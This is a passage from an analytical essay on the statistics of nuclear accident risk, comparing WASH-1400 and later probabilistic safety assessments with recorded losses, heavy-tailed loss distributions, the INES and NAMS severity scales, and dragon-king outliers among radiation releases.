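| Property damage outside the plant | Chance per reactor per year | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|
| Any core melt (most likely under $1 million) | 1 in 20,000 | 100% |
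| $150 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 2% |
| $14 billion (the maximum) | 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% |

If these figures are the probabilities of losses at least that large, the curve gets steeper as losses grow. It falls like a power law with α = 1.2 between $150 million and $1 billion, and with α = 2.6 between $1 billion and $14 billion, where it ends.

The executive summary used these results to make reassuring comparisons. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite striking a populated area.

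### What the reviewers objected to

After complaints in Congress, the NRC appointed a panel to review the study. The panel's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees and recommended wider use of them. The panel could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds on the estimate were too narrow.

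The reviewers' clearest example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which help to stop the chain reaction. Each rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single-rod failures involve all three rods, all three fail 1 time in a million. Rasmussen's team used the geometric mean of these two figures, which is 1 in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two gives 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high.

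The effect on the study's estimate for the whole shutdown system was smaller. In 659 reactor-years of experience, the NRC staff had counted one inoperable shutdown system, discovered during a test in Germany. From this, Lewis and colleagues derived a failure probability four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate.

Rasmussen's team had given their results an uncertainty of a factor of 5, which the reviewers thought too small. The uncertainty also affects the estimate of risk itself, because WASH-1400 reported medians of lognormal distributions, and for a given median, the mean of a lognormal rises with its spread. If a factor of 5 in each direction covers the middle 90% of the distribution, the mean is 1.6 times the median. With a factor of 10 it is 2.7 times the median, and with a factor of 30 it is 8.5 times. An analyst who gets the median right but understates the spread can therefore greatly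 underestimate the average frequency.

The reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 concluded. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, but the operators made emergency repairs and shut the reactor down safely. Lewis and colleagues counted such improvisation as a reason why WASH-1400 might be too pessimistic, since the study did not account for it.

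The industry thought the study was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's results were at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, and most likely quite pessimistic.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open, the reactor slowly lost coolant, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks as a bigger danger than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators, and had predicted that the containment would hold in a melt of this kind. But Bartel notes that they had not identified a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and switched off pumps they needed.

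After WASH-1400, researchers studied fires, earthquakes and human error further. In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that used more than 15 years of additional data and found the plants safer than WASH-1400 had. A German study had already reached results similar to WASH-1400's. This agreement only modestly supports the original figures, because all three studies used similar techniques and could have left out the same things.

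### Predicted and observed core damage

Sornette and colleagues count three core damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Counting each melted reactor at Fukushima separately would raise the total to five, but the test below assumes independent events, so it uses three.

At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, engineers should have expected 1 to 1.5 accidents. The table shows how often at least three would happen by chance, calculated with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events.

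| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 8% to 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.4% to 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.02% to 0.05% |

The record is therefore weak evidence against a PSA figure of 1 in 10,000. It rules out 1 in 100,000 as an average for the world's reactors over their whole history, but the lower PSA figures are for particular plants, some of them new or much improved.

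WASH-1400 does worse in the table, but it covers only American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. Without Chernobyl, the relevant figure is WASH-1400's probability of two or more accidents, which is 9% to 17% if the number of reactor-years stays about the same.

Large releases fit the predictions less well. At the predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected number so far is 0.1 to 0.15, but there have been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The probability of two or more at that rate is only 0.5% to 1%. The mismatch again depends largely on Chernobyl. Fukushima alone would not be very surprising, because the probability of at least one large release is 10% to 14%.

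### The gap above $1 billion

There have been too few meltdowns to estimate their frequency well, so Sornette and colleagues studied the size of losses. They compared a PSA loss curve with 99 accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009. They call the curve the "Farmer curve", but it is Rasmussen's curve for 100 reactors. Its predicted frequency falls quickly beyond $1 billion, while the recorded losses follow a power law with α of about 0.7. Losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the curve predicted.

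Part of that gap arises because the two sources cover different costs and facilities. The NRC study counted costs outside the plant, such as relocation, clean-up and lost use of land. It left out damage to the plant and the cost of replacing its electricity, both of which the accident record includes. Three Mile Island, for example, cost $2.8 billion in the list used earlier, nearly all of it on the site. The record also covers nuclear facilities other than power reactors. Sornette and colleagues themselves warn that the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

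A cruder check avoids most of these problems. WASH-1400 puts the chance of an accident causing more than $1 billion of damage outside the plant at 1 in a million per reactor-year, which implies 0.015 such accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. Chernobyl and Fukushima both caused far more damage than that, even after allowing for inflation. Two accidents is about 130 times the prediction, and if the estimate were right, the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 9,000. If we count only Fukushima, whose boiling-water reactors were one of the two types that Rasmussen's team studied, the predicted chance of at least one such accident is still about 1.5%.

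The size of the losses is therefore much stronger evidence against WASH-1400 than the number of core melts. It shows that the tail of the 1975 curve was too thin for the world's reactors, though not that every later PSA has the same fault. Wheatley and colleagues go further and write that studies have almost universally found that PSA dramatically underestimates accident risk. But those studies are not independent, because they all depend heavily on the same few disasters.

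### How a cascade produces a heavy tail

To explain the gap, Sornette and colleagues model an accident as a chain of stages. After an initial failure of size S₀, the accident continues to another stage with probability β and otherwise stops. Each stage does Λ times as much damage as the one before. After n stages, the damage added to the initial failure is

S = S₀(Λ + Λ² + … + Λⁿ) = s*(Λⁿ − 1)

where s* = S₀Λ/(Λ − 1). The chance that an accident gets at least this far is βⁿ. Solving the equation for n gives

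n = ln(1 + S/s*) / ln Λ

and putting this into βⁿ gives the survival function

P(loss of at least S) = (1 + S/s*)^(−α), with α = |ln β| / ln Λ

For losses much larger than s*, the loss distribution is a power law. With each additional stage, the probability of reaching it falls by a constant factor and the damage grows by a constant factor. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is α.

The derivation assumes that Λ is above 1, which means each stage adds more damage than the one before. In this model, an accident type has a heavy tail only if this condition holds. If Λ equals 1, every stage adds the same damage and the tail is exponential. If Λ is below 1, each stage adds less damage than the one before, and the total added damage cannot exceed S₀Λ/(1 − Λ).

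For the PSA curve, the best fit was β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, so α = 0.105/0.049, or about 2.2, which implies a finite mean and variance. For the accident record, the best fit was β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, so α = 0.051/0.095, or about 0.54, which implies an infinite mean and variance. The direct fit to the same record gave a higher α of 0.7, but the reported ranges for β and Λ are consistent with any α from about 0.3 to 0.8.

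The difference between the two fits is larger than it sounds when Sornette and colleagues describe it as an underestimate of just 5% in β and Λ. When β rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance that an accident stops at each stage halves, from 10% to 5%, and the average number of further stages rises from 9 to 19. The extra damage per stage also doubles, from 5% to 10%. Each change alone roughly halves α, and together they cut it to a quarter.

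The 5% also depends on how finely the model divides an accident. Merging every ten stages into one leaves α the same, because ln β and ln Λ both grow tenfold. But the chance of continuing is then 35% for the PSA curve and 60% for the record, a difference of 25 percentage points.

The stages cannot be a plant's safety barriers, because a plant has only a handful of barriers and, with Λ = 1.10, damage per stage takes about 97 stages to grow 10,000-fold. The model shows how escalation can produce a power law, and why α is so sensitive when accidents rarely stop at any given stage. It does not show that escalation caused the gap, since the fit would be the same if the PSA analysts had left out the worst kinds of accident.

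### What most studies leave out

PSA specialists reply that their typical study covers only one reactor and the failures that begin inside it. On this view, a disaster that starts with a tsunami and melts three reactors is weak evidence of whether the analysts calculated the risk of internal failures correctly. Sornette and colleagues accept much of this. They write that PSA has long served mainly as a common basis for technical discussion between regulators and industry, and that specialists do not take it to represent the true risk.

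The omissions could account for a large part of the gap. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, ran general-purpose PSA models on a large database of accident precursors, events that could have led to an accident. They attribute 95% of the risk to outside (exogenous) causes. If that is right, a study of internal causes alone would underestimate the total risk by a factor of 20, even if its calculations were correct.

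Treating reactors separately causes a similar error. If three reactors on one site each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in a given year, an analyst who assumes independence will put the chance of core damage at all three that year at 1 in a trillion. But if a single flood can disable all three, the chance is close to that of the flood. This is called accumulation, and it makes the largest losses larger and more likely than an analyst would estimate from a one-reactor study.

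The reply is a good defence of PSA as a way to find weak points in a plant. For example, Rasmussen's team traced the largest contribution to core melts in one type of reactor to a valve problem, which the affected plants had dealt with by 1978. It is a weaker defence of WASH-1400's estimate of total risk. WASH-1400 said that it had considered earthquakes, floods and tornadoes, and that it was unlikely to have missed any accident that would significantly change the overall risk. Anyone who uses a PSA result to set insurance or policy needs to know which causes it covers, and should not assume that the causes it leaves out add no risk.

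Risk assessments have widened in scope, and some of that change began before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Bartel describes US studies of fires, earthquakes and external floods, and of the risks when a reactor is not at full power. After Fukushima, the NRC had American plants reassess their earthquake and flood hazards. It also began a level 3 study of the Vogtle site in Georgia that covers two reactors together with their spent fuel. Regulation has changed more slowly. A 2012 report proposed that the NRC formally adopt a framework based on managing risk, but by 2016 the agency had not acted on the proposal, and many of its rules still relied on fixed design requirements.

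Sornette and Ayoub calculate that if designers of new reactors concentrated on exogenous causes, Fukushima-scale accidents could fall to about one every 300 years across the worldwide fleet. With about 440 reactors, that is one in 130,000 reactor-years.

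## What the record of nuclear accident losses shows

Most published estimates of the tail of nuclear losses are derived from one list of accidents, which the energy-policy researcher Benjamin Sovacool published in 2008. Other researchers have since enlarged it, and in 2018 a group at ETH Zurich described a new and better-sourced collection. In all of the estimates the tail is heavy, with α below 1. Estimates of how heavy it is, and of whether it grew heavier after 1980, depend on a few accidents whose costs researchers have revised several times, in one case by a factor of at least 40.

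### The databases

Sovacool searched archives, news articles and press-wire reports to compile the list of 99 accidents that Sornette and colleagues compared with the PSA curve. He included accidents that caused a death or at least $50,000 of property damage. In a 2011 Daily Kos post, he noted that the nuclear industry counts accidents differently and that his table left out the then-recent events in Japan. Hofert and Wüthrich used an updated list of 102 accidents that included Fukushima.

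In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues, including Sovacool, extended the list to 174 events from 1946 to 2014 under the same entry rule. They searched for phrases such as "nuclear power" in the same sentence as words such as "explosion" or "leak", and kept an event only if a published source confirmed it. These sources were scientific papers, regulatory filings, press releases and newspaper articles in English. Besides the costs listed earlier, such as clean-up and $6 million per death, each event's total includes destroyed property, emergency response, and court and insurance claims.

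The dollar value assigned to a death has little effect on the size of the largest losses. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, attribute at least 573 immediate deaths to the Fukushima evacuation. At $6 million each, those deaths come to $3.4 billion, or 2% of the paper's $166 billion figure for the whole accident. The paper lists 216 events, 104 of which cost at least $20 million.

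In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) describe the ETH Zurich collection, which then had about 900 events. They consulted more than 1,000 documents, found official sources for over 90% of the events, and dropped any event they could not understand reasonably well. Instead of using the $50,000 rule, they aim to include every event at level 2 or above on the official severity scale (described below) and every safety-relevant event that cost more than $100 million. According to *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, the collection had grown to 1,250 events by 2021 and focused on safety significance.

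The databases differ in how they treat military sites. The fourth-costliest event in the 2015 list happened at Rocky Flats, an American nuclear weapons plant, and the tenth at Kyshtym, where the Soviet Union made plutonium for bombs. The ETH group counts 17 events at military facilities separately and leaves them out of its cost totals, because those sites had a different purpose and very different operating conditions and oversight.

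### Published values of α

| Fit | Losses used | Threshold | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofert and Wüthrich, all losses | 61 | $20 million | 0.56 |
| Hofert and Wüthrich, largest losses | 19 | about $150 million | 0.79 |
| Sornette and colleagues | from a list of 99 | $30 million | 0.7 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, after 1980 | 59 | $20 million | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, all years | 23 | $800 million | 0.87 |

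These values are not fully independent, because they all come from versions of Sovacool's list. But the 99 events that Sornette and colleagues used end in 2009, so Fukushima did not contribute to the heavy tail they found.

The post-1980 fit holds up well over a wide range of losses. Wheatley and colleagues got an α between 0.5 and 0.6 for every threshold from $20 million to $1 billion. As a rough check, an α of 0.55 and a threshold of $20 million imply a median loss of about $70 million, and the actual median was $77 million. They got the same range for α in the version of the paper published in 2017, which uses more data.

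The two fits that use only the largest losses give an α closer to 1, at 0.87 (standard error 0.16) for losses above $800 million and 0.79 (standard error 0.19) for losses above $150 million. Both are compatible with an α slightly above 1, and therefore with a finite mean. The fits that exclude a finite mean are precise because they include the many losses between $20 million and a few hundred million. Those losses give information about catastrophes only if the same power law also holds for the largest losses. That assumption is reasonable for the years after 1980, but less so for the whole record, where the slope changes at around $800 million.

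### How often accidents happen

Accidents have become much rarer per operating reactor. Wheatley and colleagues modelled the yearly number of accidents with losses above $20 million as a Poisson count, with a rate per reactor that changes by a fixed percentage each year. They fitted a single trend to the years 1970 to 2014 and found that the rate fell by about 5% a year, to 0.0018 accidents per reactor-year in 2014.

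Separate trends before and after Chernobyl in 1986 fit better. Their coefficients imply a rate of about 0.010 just before the accident and 0.004 just after it. The rate then fell to 0.0027 by 2014, a decline too small to distinguish from no change. Wheatley and colleagues recommend a figure of 0.002–0.003, or about one accident a year among the 388 reactors then in operation. Using the larger 2016 list, they raised the range slightly to 0.0025–0.0035. Hofert and Wüthrich's 0.0029 falls within both ranges.

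The researchers count accidents across the whole nuclear industry, including some at mines, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, but divide them by the number of reactors alone to get a rate per reactor-year. The rate at reactors themselves must therefore be lower.

Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. Between 1980 and 2014, North America had 30% of the world's reactor-years but half of the accidents above $20 million. Its rate was 0.0074 per reactor-year, three times Western Europe's. Hofert and Wüthrich noticed that every Asian accident in the older list had happened in India or Japan. American reactors may have had more accidents than others, but American regulators also publish more, and researchers who read English-language newspapers will find more American accidents.

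If the missing accidents are mostly moderate, the true rate is higher than the published one and the true tail is lighter. Researchers are unlikely to have overlooked another Chernobyl, so the two errors partly cancel in an estimate of how often the largest disasters happen, but not if the rate comes from one study and α from another.

### The change around 1980

Wheatley and colleagues noticed that losses looked different after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The 44 accidents above $20 million before 1980 had a median cost of $283 million. The 59 later ones had a lower median, $77 million, but a heavier tail. The test mentioned earlier gave p = 0.015 for this difference.

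Wheatley and colleagues think that better reporting and better safety both contributed to the lower median. If companies reported more small accidents after 1979, the median would fall even if safety stayed the same. But the number of large accidents also fell, which suggests that safety improved. Better reporting cannot explain that fall, because it adds accidents to the list. Half of the 44 early accidents, or 22, cost more than $283 million. The fitted power law implies that about 14 of the 59 later accidents cost that much, although reactors ran for about 13,900 reactor-years between 1980 and 2014, several times the total before 1980.

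There is much less evidence that the tail became heavier. In the 2015 list, accidents before 1980 were more likely than later ones to exceed any given amount up to about $4 billion. Later accidents were more likely to exceed amounts above that. Three of the 59 later accidents cost more than $5 billion (Fukushima, Chernobyl and one at Tsuruga in Japan), compared with one of the 44 earlier ones (Rocky Flats). That difference could easily arise by chance. The test that gave p = 0.015 is most sensitive to differences in the middle of a distribution, so it supports the fall in the median far more than a change in the tail.

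Wheatley and colleagues also describe the early losses as decaying exponentially. An exponential distribution with the same median would produce one or two accidents above $1.3 billion among the 44, but the list has 11. An exponential therefore does not fit all the early losses, though it might fit the largest ones alone.

They write that extreme accidents became more frequent after Three Mile Island, but this is true only relative to smaller accidents. The rate of disasters above $5 billion per reactor-year was, if anything, lower afterwards, with three in 13,900 reactor-years compared with one in the much shorter period before 1980. The tail can become heavier while disasters become rarer if safety measures prevent moderate accidents more effectively than extreme ones.

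Sornette and colleagues had looked for such a change by dividing the record into the periods before Three Mile Island, between that accident and Chernobyl, and after Chernobyl. They found no significant difference in the distribution of losses. When they estimated α for successive groups of 25 events, the values clustered around 0.7.

Their data could hardly have revealed the change, though. The list then had only about 60 losses above $20 million, or around 20 for each of three periods. With α = 0.7 and 20 losses, the standard error is 0.16, so the values of α for two periods would have to differ by more than 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing values of α is also a poor way to detect typical losses shrinking while the largest grow, because a single exponent mixes the two effects. By 2015 the list was much longer, and Wheatley and colleagues compared whole distributions for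 two periods.

The two papers agree that accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl but that the distribution of their sizes changed little. Wheatley and colleagues compared losses from the 1980s with losses after 1990 and found almost no difference (p = 0.98).

### What the three big accidents cost

The table gives the costs of the three best-known accidents in billions of dollars. The figures use prices from different years, but inflation accounts for only a few per cent of the changes.

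| Version | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 list | 2.8 | 32 | 166 |
| 2016 list | 11 | 259 | 166 |
| ETH collection, 2018 | 110–225 | 213–356 | 244–415 |
| ETH collection, without safety retrofits | 10–25 | 211–348 | 184–295 |

Wheatley and colleagues explain in a footnote that they calculated their $166 billion figure for Fukushima by taking $150 billion from a Reuters special report, adjusting it for inflation and adding a dollar value for the deaths. Hofert and Wüthrich had used a first estimate of $28 billion.

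The estimated cost of Chernobyl rose eightfold between the 2015 and 2016 lists. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, March 2016) still gave about $32 billion. A critic of that figure, writing on the website of the Russian political party Yabloko, used official estimates from Ukraine, Belarus and Russia to argue for at least $500 billion. The ETH group reconciled several official and scientific reports to reach an estimate of $213 billion to $356 billion, most of it economic damage to the public.

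For Three Mile Island, nearly all of the increase in 2018 comes from counting more kinds of costs. The accident cost $5 billion to $10 billion on the site and very little outside it. The ETH group adds the cost of replacement electricity and $100 billion to $200 billion for the safety improvements that regulators around the world then required. The group concedes that the improvements could be left out, since they also had benefits. For Fukushima, replacement power and retrofits make up well over half of the total. Without them, the accident cost $84 billion to $145 billion.

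Loss estimates can depend heavily on which kinds of damage they include. An official estimate by the French nuclear safety institute IRSN put the cost of a hypothetical major accident in France at just under $500 billion, including $200 billion for damage to reputation. The ETH group assigns no figure to reputational damage for the real accidents.

The effect of these revisions on α depends on the threshold. For the 11 losses above $2 billion in the 2015 list, the simple estimator gives α = 0.84. Four of the 11, including those at Rocky Flats and Kyshtym, date from the 1950s and are absent from the 2016 list of costliest events. Removing them lowers α to 0.67, and using the new costs for Chernobyl and Three Mile Island lowers it further, to 0.50. (The earlier figure of 0.58 for this threshold includes an eighth event, at Jaslovske Bohunice, whose cost of $1.96 billion rounds up to $2 billion.)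 The standard errors are between 0.19 and 0.25, so these values do not differ significantly from one another. But α = 0.84 implies that one loss in 27 above $2 billion will exceed $100 billion, while α = 0.50 implies one in 7.

The ETH group has not published an α for its new cost figures, but its totals are detailed enough to calculate a range. Forty events at power plants cost more than $1 billion. The group lists six of these separately and gives a combined cost for the other 34, which cost between $1 billion and $5 billion each. If every cost is at the midpoint of its range, α is between 0.66 and 0.80. Leaving out the retrofits raises it to between 0.73 and 0.90. If every cost is at the low end of its range, α is between 0.86 and 1.09. The new data, which have better sources and different accounting, therefore still have a heavy tail and an α close to the older estimates, but they don't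 show whether the mean is finite.

The new accounting undermines the claim that the tail became heavier after 1980. Four events in the collection cost more than $30 billion: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire of 1975, which led to $30 billion to $50 billion of retrofits across the industry. Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry both happened before 1980. Leaving out the retrofits restores the contrast between the periods, because Three Mile Island then falls to $10 billion to $25 billion and Browns Ferry to less than $4 billion. The conclusion therefore depends partly on whether an accident's cost includes the retrofits that followed it.

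Tsuruga is the third-costliest event in the 2015 and 2016 lists, at $15.5 billion, but it is not among the power-plant events above $5 billion in the ETH collection. The 2016 list of costliest events, which the University of Sussex published, puts the 1982 accident at Chernobyl at $1.1 billion, but the ETH group estimates that it cost between $10 million and $100 million. Errors of this size in individual losses are a good reason to distrust any fit that depends on the exact order of the largest events.

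### INES and NAMS

Nuclear accidents are usually measured by severity rather than dollar cost. Since 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event is. Level 0 is for events below the scale, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each step up is meant to represent a roughly tenfold increase in severity.

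The same INES level can reflect harm to people, a release of radiation, or how close a plant came to an accident. The IAEA's public list includes two level 2 events from 2026. In one, a Spanish reactor's steam-line valves were inoperable for longer than its rules allow. In the other, a radiographer in a French hospital became contaminated while preparing a scan. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, warns that its counts of reported events are not in themselves a measure of safety.

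Near misses cannot score above level 3. Wheatley and colleagues give the example of an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident, which would be equivalent to level 6 if each level means a tenfold increase. The scale also has little connection with cost, as these examples from the ETH collection show.

| Event | INES level | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1982: ruptured pipes, minor release | 5 | $10–100 million |
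| Tokaimura, 1999: uncontrolled chain reaction, two deaths | 4 | $200–300 million |
| Browns Ferry, 1975: cable fire | 3 | $32–54 billion |
| Cook, 1997: three-year shutdown over design concerns | 1 | $3.6–5 billion |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2007: earthquake, safe shutdown | 0 | $12.6–16.1 billion |

In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues fitted a straight line to the events that had both an INES level and a cost C in millions of dollars:

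log₁₀ C = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES

Each extra level therefore multiplies the cost by 10^0.43, or about 2.7, rather than by 10. The line gives a cost of $4.5 billion at level 7. Fukushima cost $166 billion, 37 times as much, which corresponds to a level of about 10.6 if the line is extended. Chernobyl, at the 2015 figure of $32 billion, would be at about 9. The 2017 version of the paper, which used a higher cost for Chernobyl, put both disasters between 10 and 11.

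The figure of 10.6 makes INES look worse than it is, because cost rises slowly with INES level on the fitted line. If each level meant a tenfold increase in cost, a loss 37 times the size expected at level 7 would be at 8.6. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that the IAEA did not design INES to measure money. Only 72 of their 174 events have an INES level, including 74% of those in Western Europe but 20% of those in North America, so the line is fitted to a selective sample. The comparison does show that the top level, which contains two events, covers too wide a range of accidents to be useful for estimating a tail.

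The Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, or NAMS, avoids this ceiling. The magnitude is

M = log₁₀(20R)

where R is the radiation released, in terabecquerels. It is continuous and has no maximum, and the factor of 20 makes it match INES as closely as possible for a set of reference events. Chernobyl has a magnitude of 8.0, which corresponds to 5 million terabecquerels, and Fukushima has 7.5. Measured by radiation instead of cost, Fukushima is therefore within one level of its official 7.

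NAMS is logarithmic, so if radiation releases follow a power law, their magnitudes follow an exponential distribution. Wheatley and colleagues found that pattern between magnitudes 2 and 5. The four largest releases are bigger than it predicts, so they may be dragon-kings, outliers that don't belong to the same distribution as the smaller events.

NAMS has gaps too. Only 33 of the 174 events have a magnitude, and an event that releases nothing, such as a near miss, has none. Some of the values are also open to dispute. Three Mile Island has a magnitude of 7.9, almost equal to Chernobyl's, but an INES level of only 5. Sornette and colleagues left Three Mile Island out of their count of large releases because they judged that it released only small amounts of radioactive gases and iodine.

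### Objections to the record

The strongest criticism of the data comes from people who have used them. Sornette and colleagues warned against basing policy on Sovacool's list, and the ETH group, which includes two of the three researchers behind the 2015 and 2016 lists, describes its own collection as of much higher quality. Wheatley and colleagues defend the older lists by saying that they published the data so that anyone could correct them, and that they fitted only losses above $20 million, which reporters and regulators are less likely to miss. That threshold reduces the problem of missing accidents but does not correct inaccurate cost estimates, and the revisions to the Chernobyl and Tsuruga figures show that the costs of even very large accidents could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

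The same researchers defend counting accidents at fuel factories, mines and waste stores together with reactor accidents. They say that INES also covers all these facilities, that the risk of nuclear power includes making and handling its fuel, and that many sites combine several activities. Sellafield in England, for example, has reactors, reprocessing plants and waste stores. These are good reasons to include such accidents in an estimate for the whole industry, but they don't help someone who wants to insure a single reactor.

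The mixture probably has little effect on the current tail. In the ETH collection, the 83 events at civilian facilities other than power plants cost $4 billion to $8 billion in total, about 1% of the cost of events at power plants. But that total excludes Sellafield, where cleaning up and decommissioning the civilian part will cost over $110 billion. The ETH group treats Sellafield as a legacy of hasty military construction, but a critic could equally call it the fourth-largest loss in the industry's history, accumulated over decades instead of in one accident.

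*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) argues that accident records from different reactors can be pooled because most reactors belong to the same generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers. Many engineers object that past accidents happened at old reactors, that operators fixed the faults afterwards, and that each reactor is unique, so a pooled record reveals little about any of them. Sornette's team calls this view the "snowflake fallacy" on a page hosted by the Chinese university SUSTech.

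They also point out that every major accident had a forerunner. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, two years before the same fault at Three Mile Island. A reactor at Leningrad lost coolant and released radiation for a month in 1975, eleven years before the disaster at Chernobyl. In 1999 high winds and tides flooded part of the Blayais plant in France, twelve years before Fukushima. These repetitions would be hard to explain if every reactor were unique. The repetitions also show that operators at other plants did not always fix a known fault in time.

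Wheatley and colleagues say they left new designs, such as the European Pressurised Reactor, out of their 2016 analysis because these had too little operating experience, so their α describes the existing fleet. Chernobyl had design weaknesses that modern reactors lack, but the heavy tail does not depend on that one reactor design. Removing Chernobyl from the ETH figures gives an α between 0.71 and 0.88.

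Some in the industry would rather measure accidents by deaths. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* describes the few accidents as spectacular but of little consequence in human fatalities. The ETH figures partly support this. Harm to life and health makes up less than 10% of Fukushima's cost, and probably less than 25% of Chernobyl's even if small doses of radiation are as harmful as the standard cautious model assumes. A tail exponent for dollar losses therefore mostly reflects the costs of evacuated land, idle reactors and new safety equipment. It is relevant to an insurer or a finance ministry, but anyone concerned with radiation deaths would need a separate analysis.

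### Estimates from near misses

More recent studies rely less on the few large losses and more on precursors, which are events that would have damaged a reactor core if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate the probability that each precursor would have led to core damage, then add up the probabilities. A hundred precursors with a 1% chance each count as one expected core-damage accident. Precursors give analysts far more data than the handful of actual meltdowns.

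Using this method, Wheatley and colleagues found that the frequency of core damage at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Their figures support current estimates of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The method can still miss accidents that nobody has modelled. Between 2000 and 2010, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's models missed 30% of significant precursors.

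Wheatley and colleagues multiply a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years by an average cost of $100 billion, and calculate that accidents cost society about $10 million per reactor-year, or 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is similar to the accident cost they cite for renewables and several times lower than the one for fossil fuels. This conclusion is much milder than in 2015, but the estimated risk is no lower. The smallest of the earlier figures for the average yearly loss, $1.5 billion across 388 reactors, is only about $4 million per reactor. The average cost of $100 billion is an assumption, since a power law with α below 1 has no finite average unless losses have an upper limit. They still call the risk heavy-tailed and recommend making accidents less severe as well as less frequent.

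In their 2022 study of precursors, Sornette and Ayoub found that the severities of near misses also follow a Pareto distribution, with a separate group of runaway events at the top.

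## Checking whether the largest disasters follow the same curve

A power law can fit most of a record well and still be wrong about the worst disasters. The largest events may lie above the fitted curve because another process makes them bigger, as with the runaway group at the top of Sornette and Ayoub's near misses. Ignoring that process makes catastrophes look too rare. There may also be a physical limit on the size of losses, and a curve that ignores it makes catastrophes look too common. Both mistakes are easy to make with a short record.

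### The dragon-king idea

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argued that some extreme events do not fit power laws, and called them dragon-kings. They are so large that they appear to come from a different process than the smaller events. "King" refers to royal fortunes, which can be far larger than the Pareto distribution of the subjects' wealth predicts, and "dragon" refers to an animal from outside the ordinary animal kingdom.

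*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes a simulation that produces such events. A row of blocks, joined by springs, slides over a rough surface. The number of blocks that slip together follows a power law when the springs are fairly loose. With stiff springs, all the blocks sometimes slip at once, much more often than the smaller slips would suggest.

Dragon-kings are harder to find in real data. Sornette wrote that no single method can diagnose them, and the 2013 review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* found the evidence inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes.

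### Four large radiation releases

The best evidence for nuclear dragon-kings comes from radiation releases. Wheatley and colleagues studied the 15 events with a magnitude above 3.5 on the logarithmic NAMS scale. Eleven are below about 5 and fit the exponential curve expected under a power law reasonably well. The other four (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym) are between 7 and 8.

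To keep these four from distorting the fit, Wheatley and colleagues used only the fact that they were larger than the rest, not their exact sizes. The fitted exponential falls at a rate r of 0.72 per unit of magnitude, with a standard error of 0.3. Each unit is a tenfold increase in radiation, so α for the radiation itself is 0.72/ln 10, or about 0.31. At that rate, 8% of the 15 events, or 1.2, should exceed magnitude 7.

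They then compared a plain exponential with a mixture model, in which an event comes from the exponential with probability w and otherwise from a normal distribution:

f(M) = w r e^(−r(M − 3.5)) + (1 − w) φ(M; μ, σ)

Here M is the magnitude and φ is the normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best fit had w = 0.74, μ = 7.68 and σ = 0.29. A likelihood-ratio test favoured the mixture over the plain exponential with p = 0.04. Each of the four large releases has at least a 94% probability of belonging to the normal group under the fitted mixture, while the fifth largest has a probability near zero.

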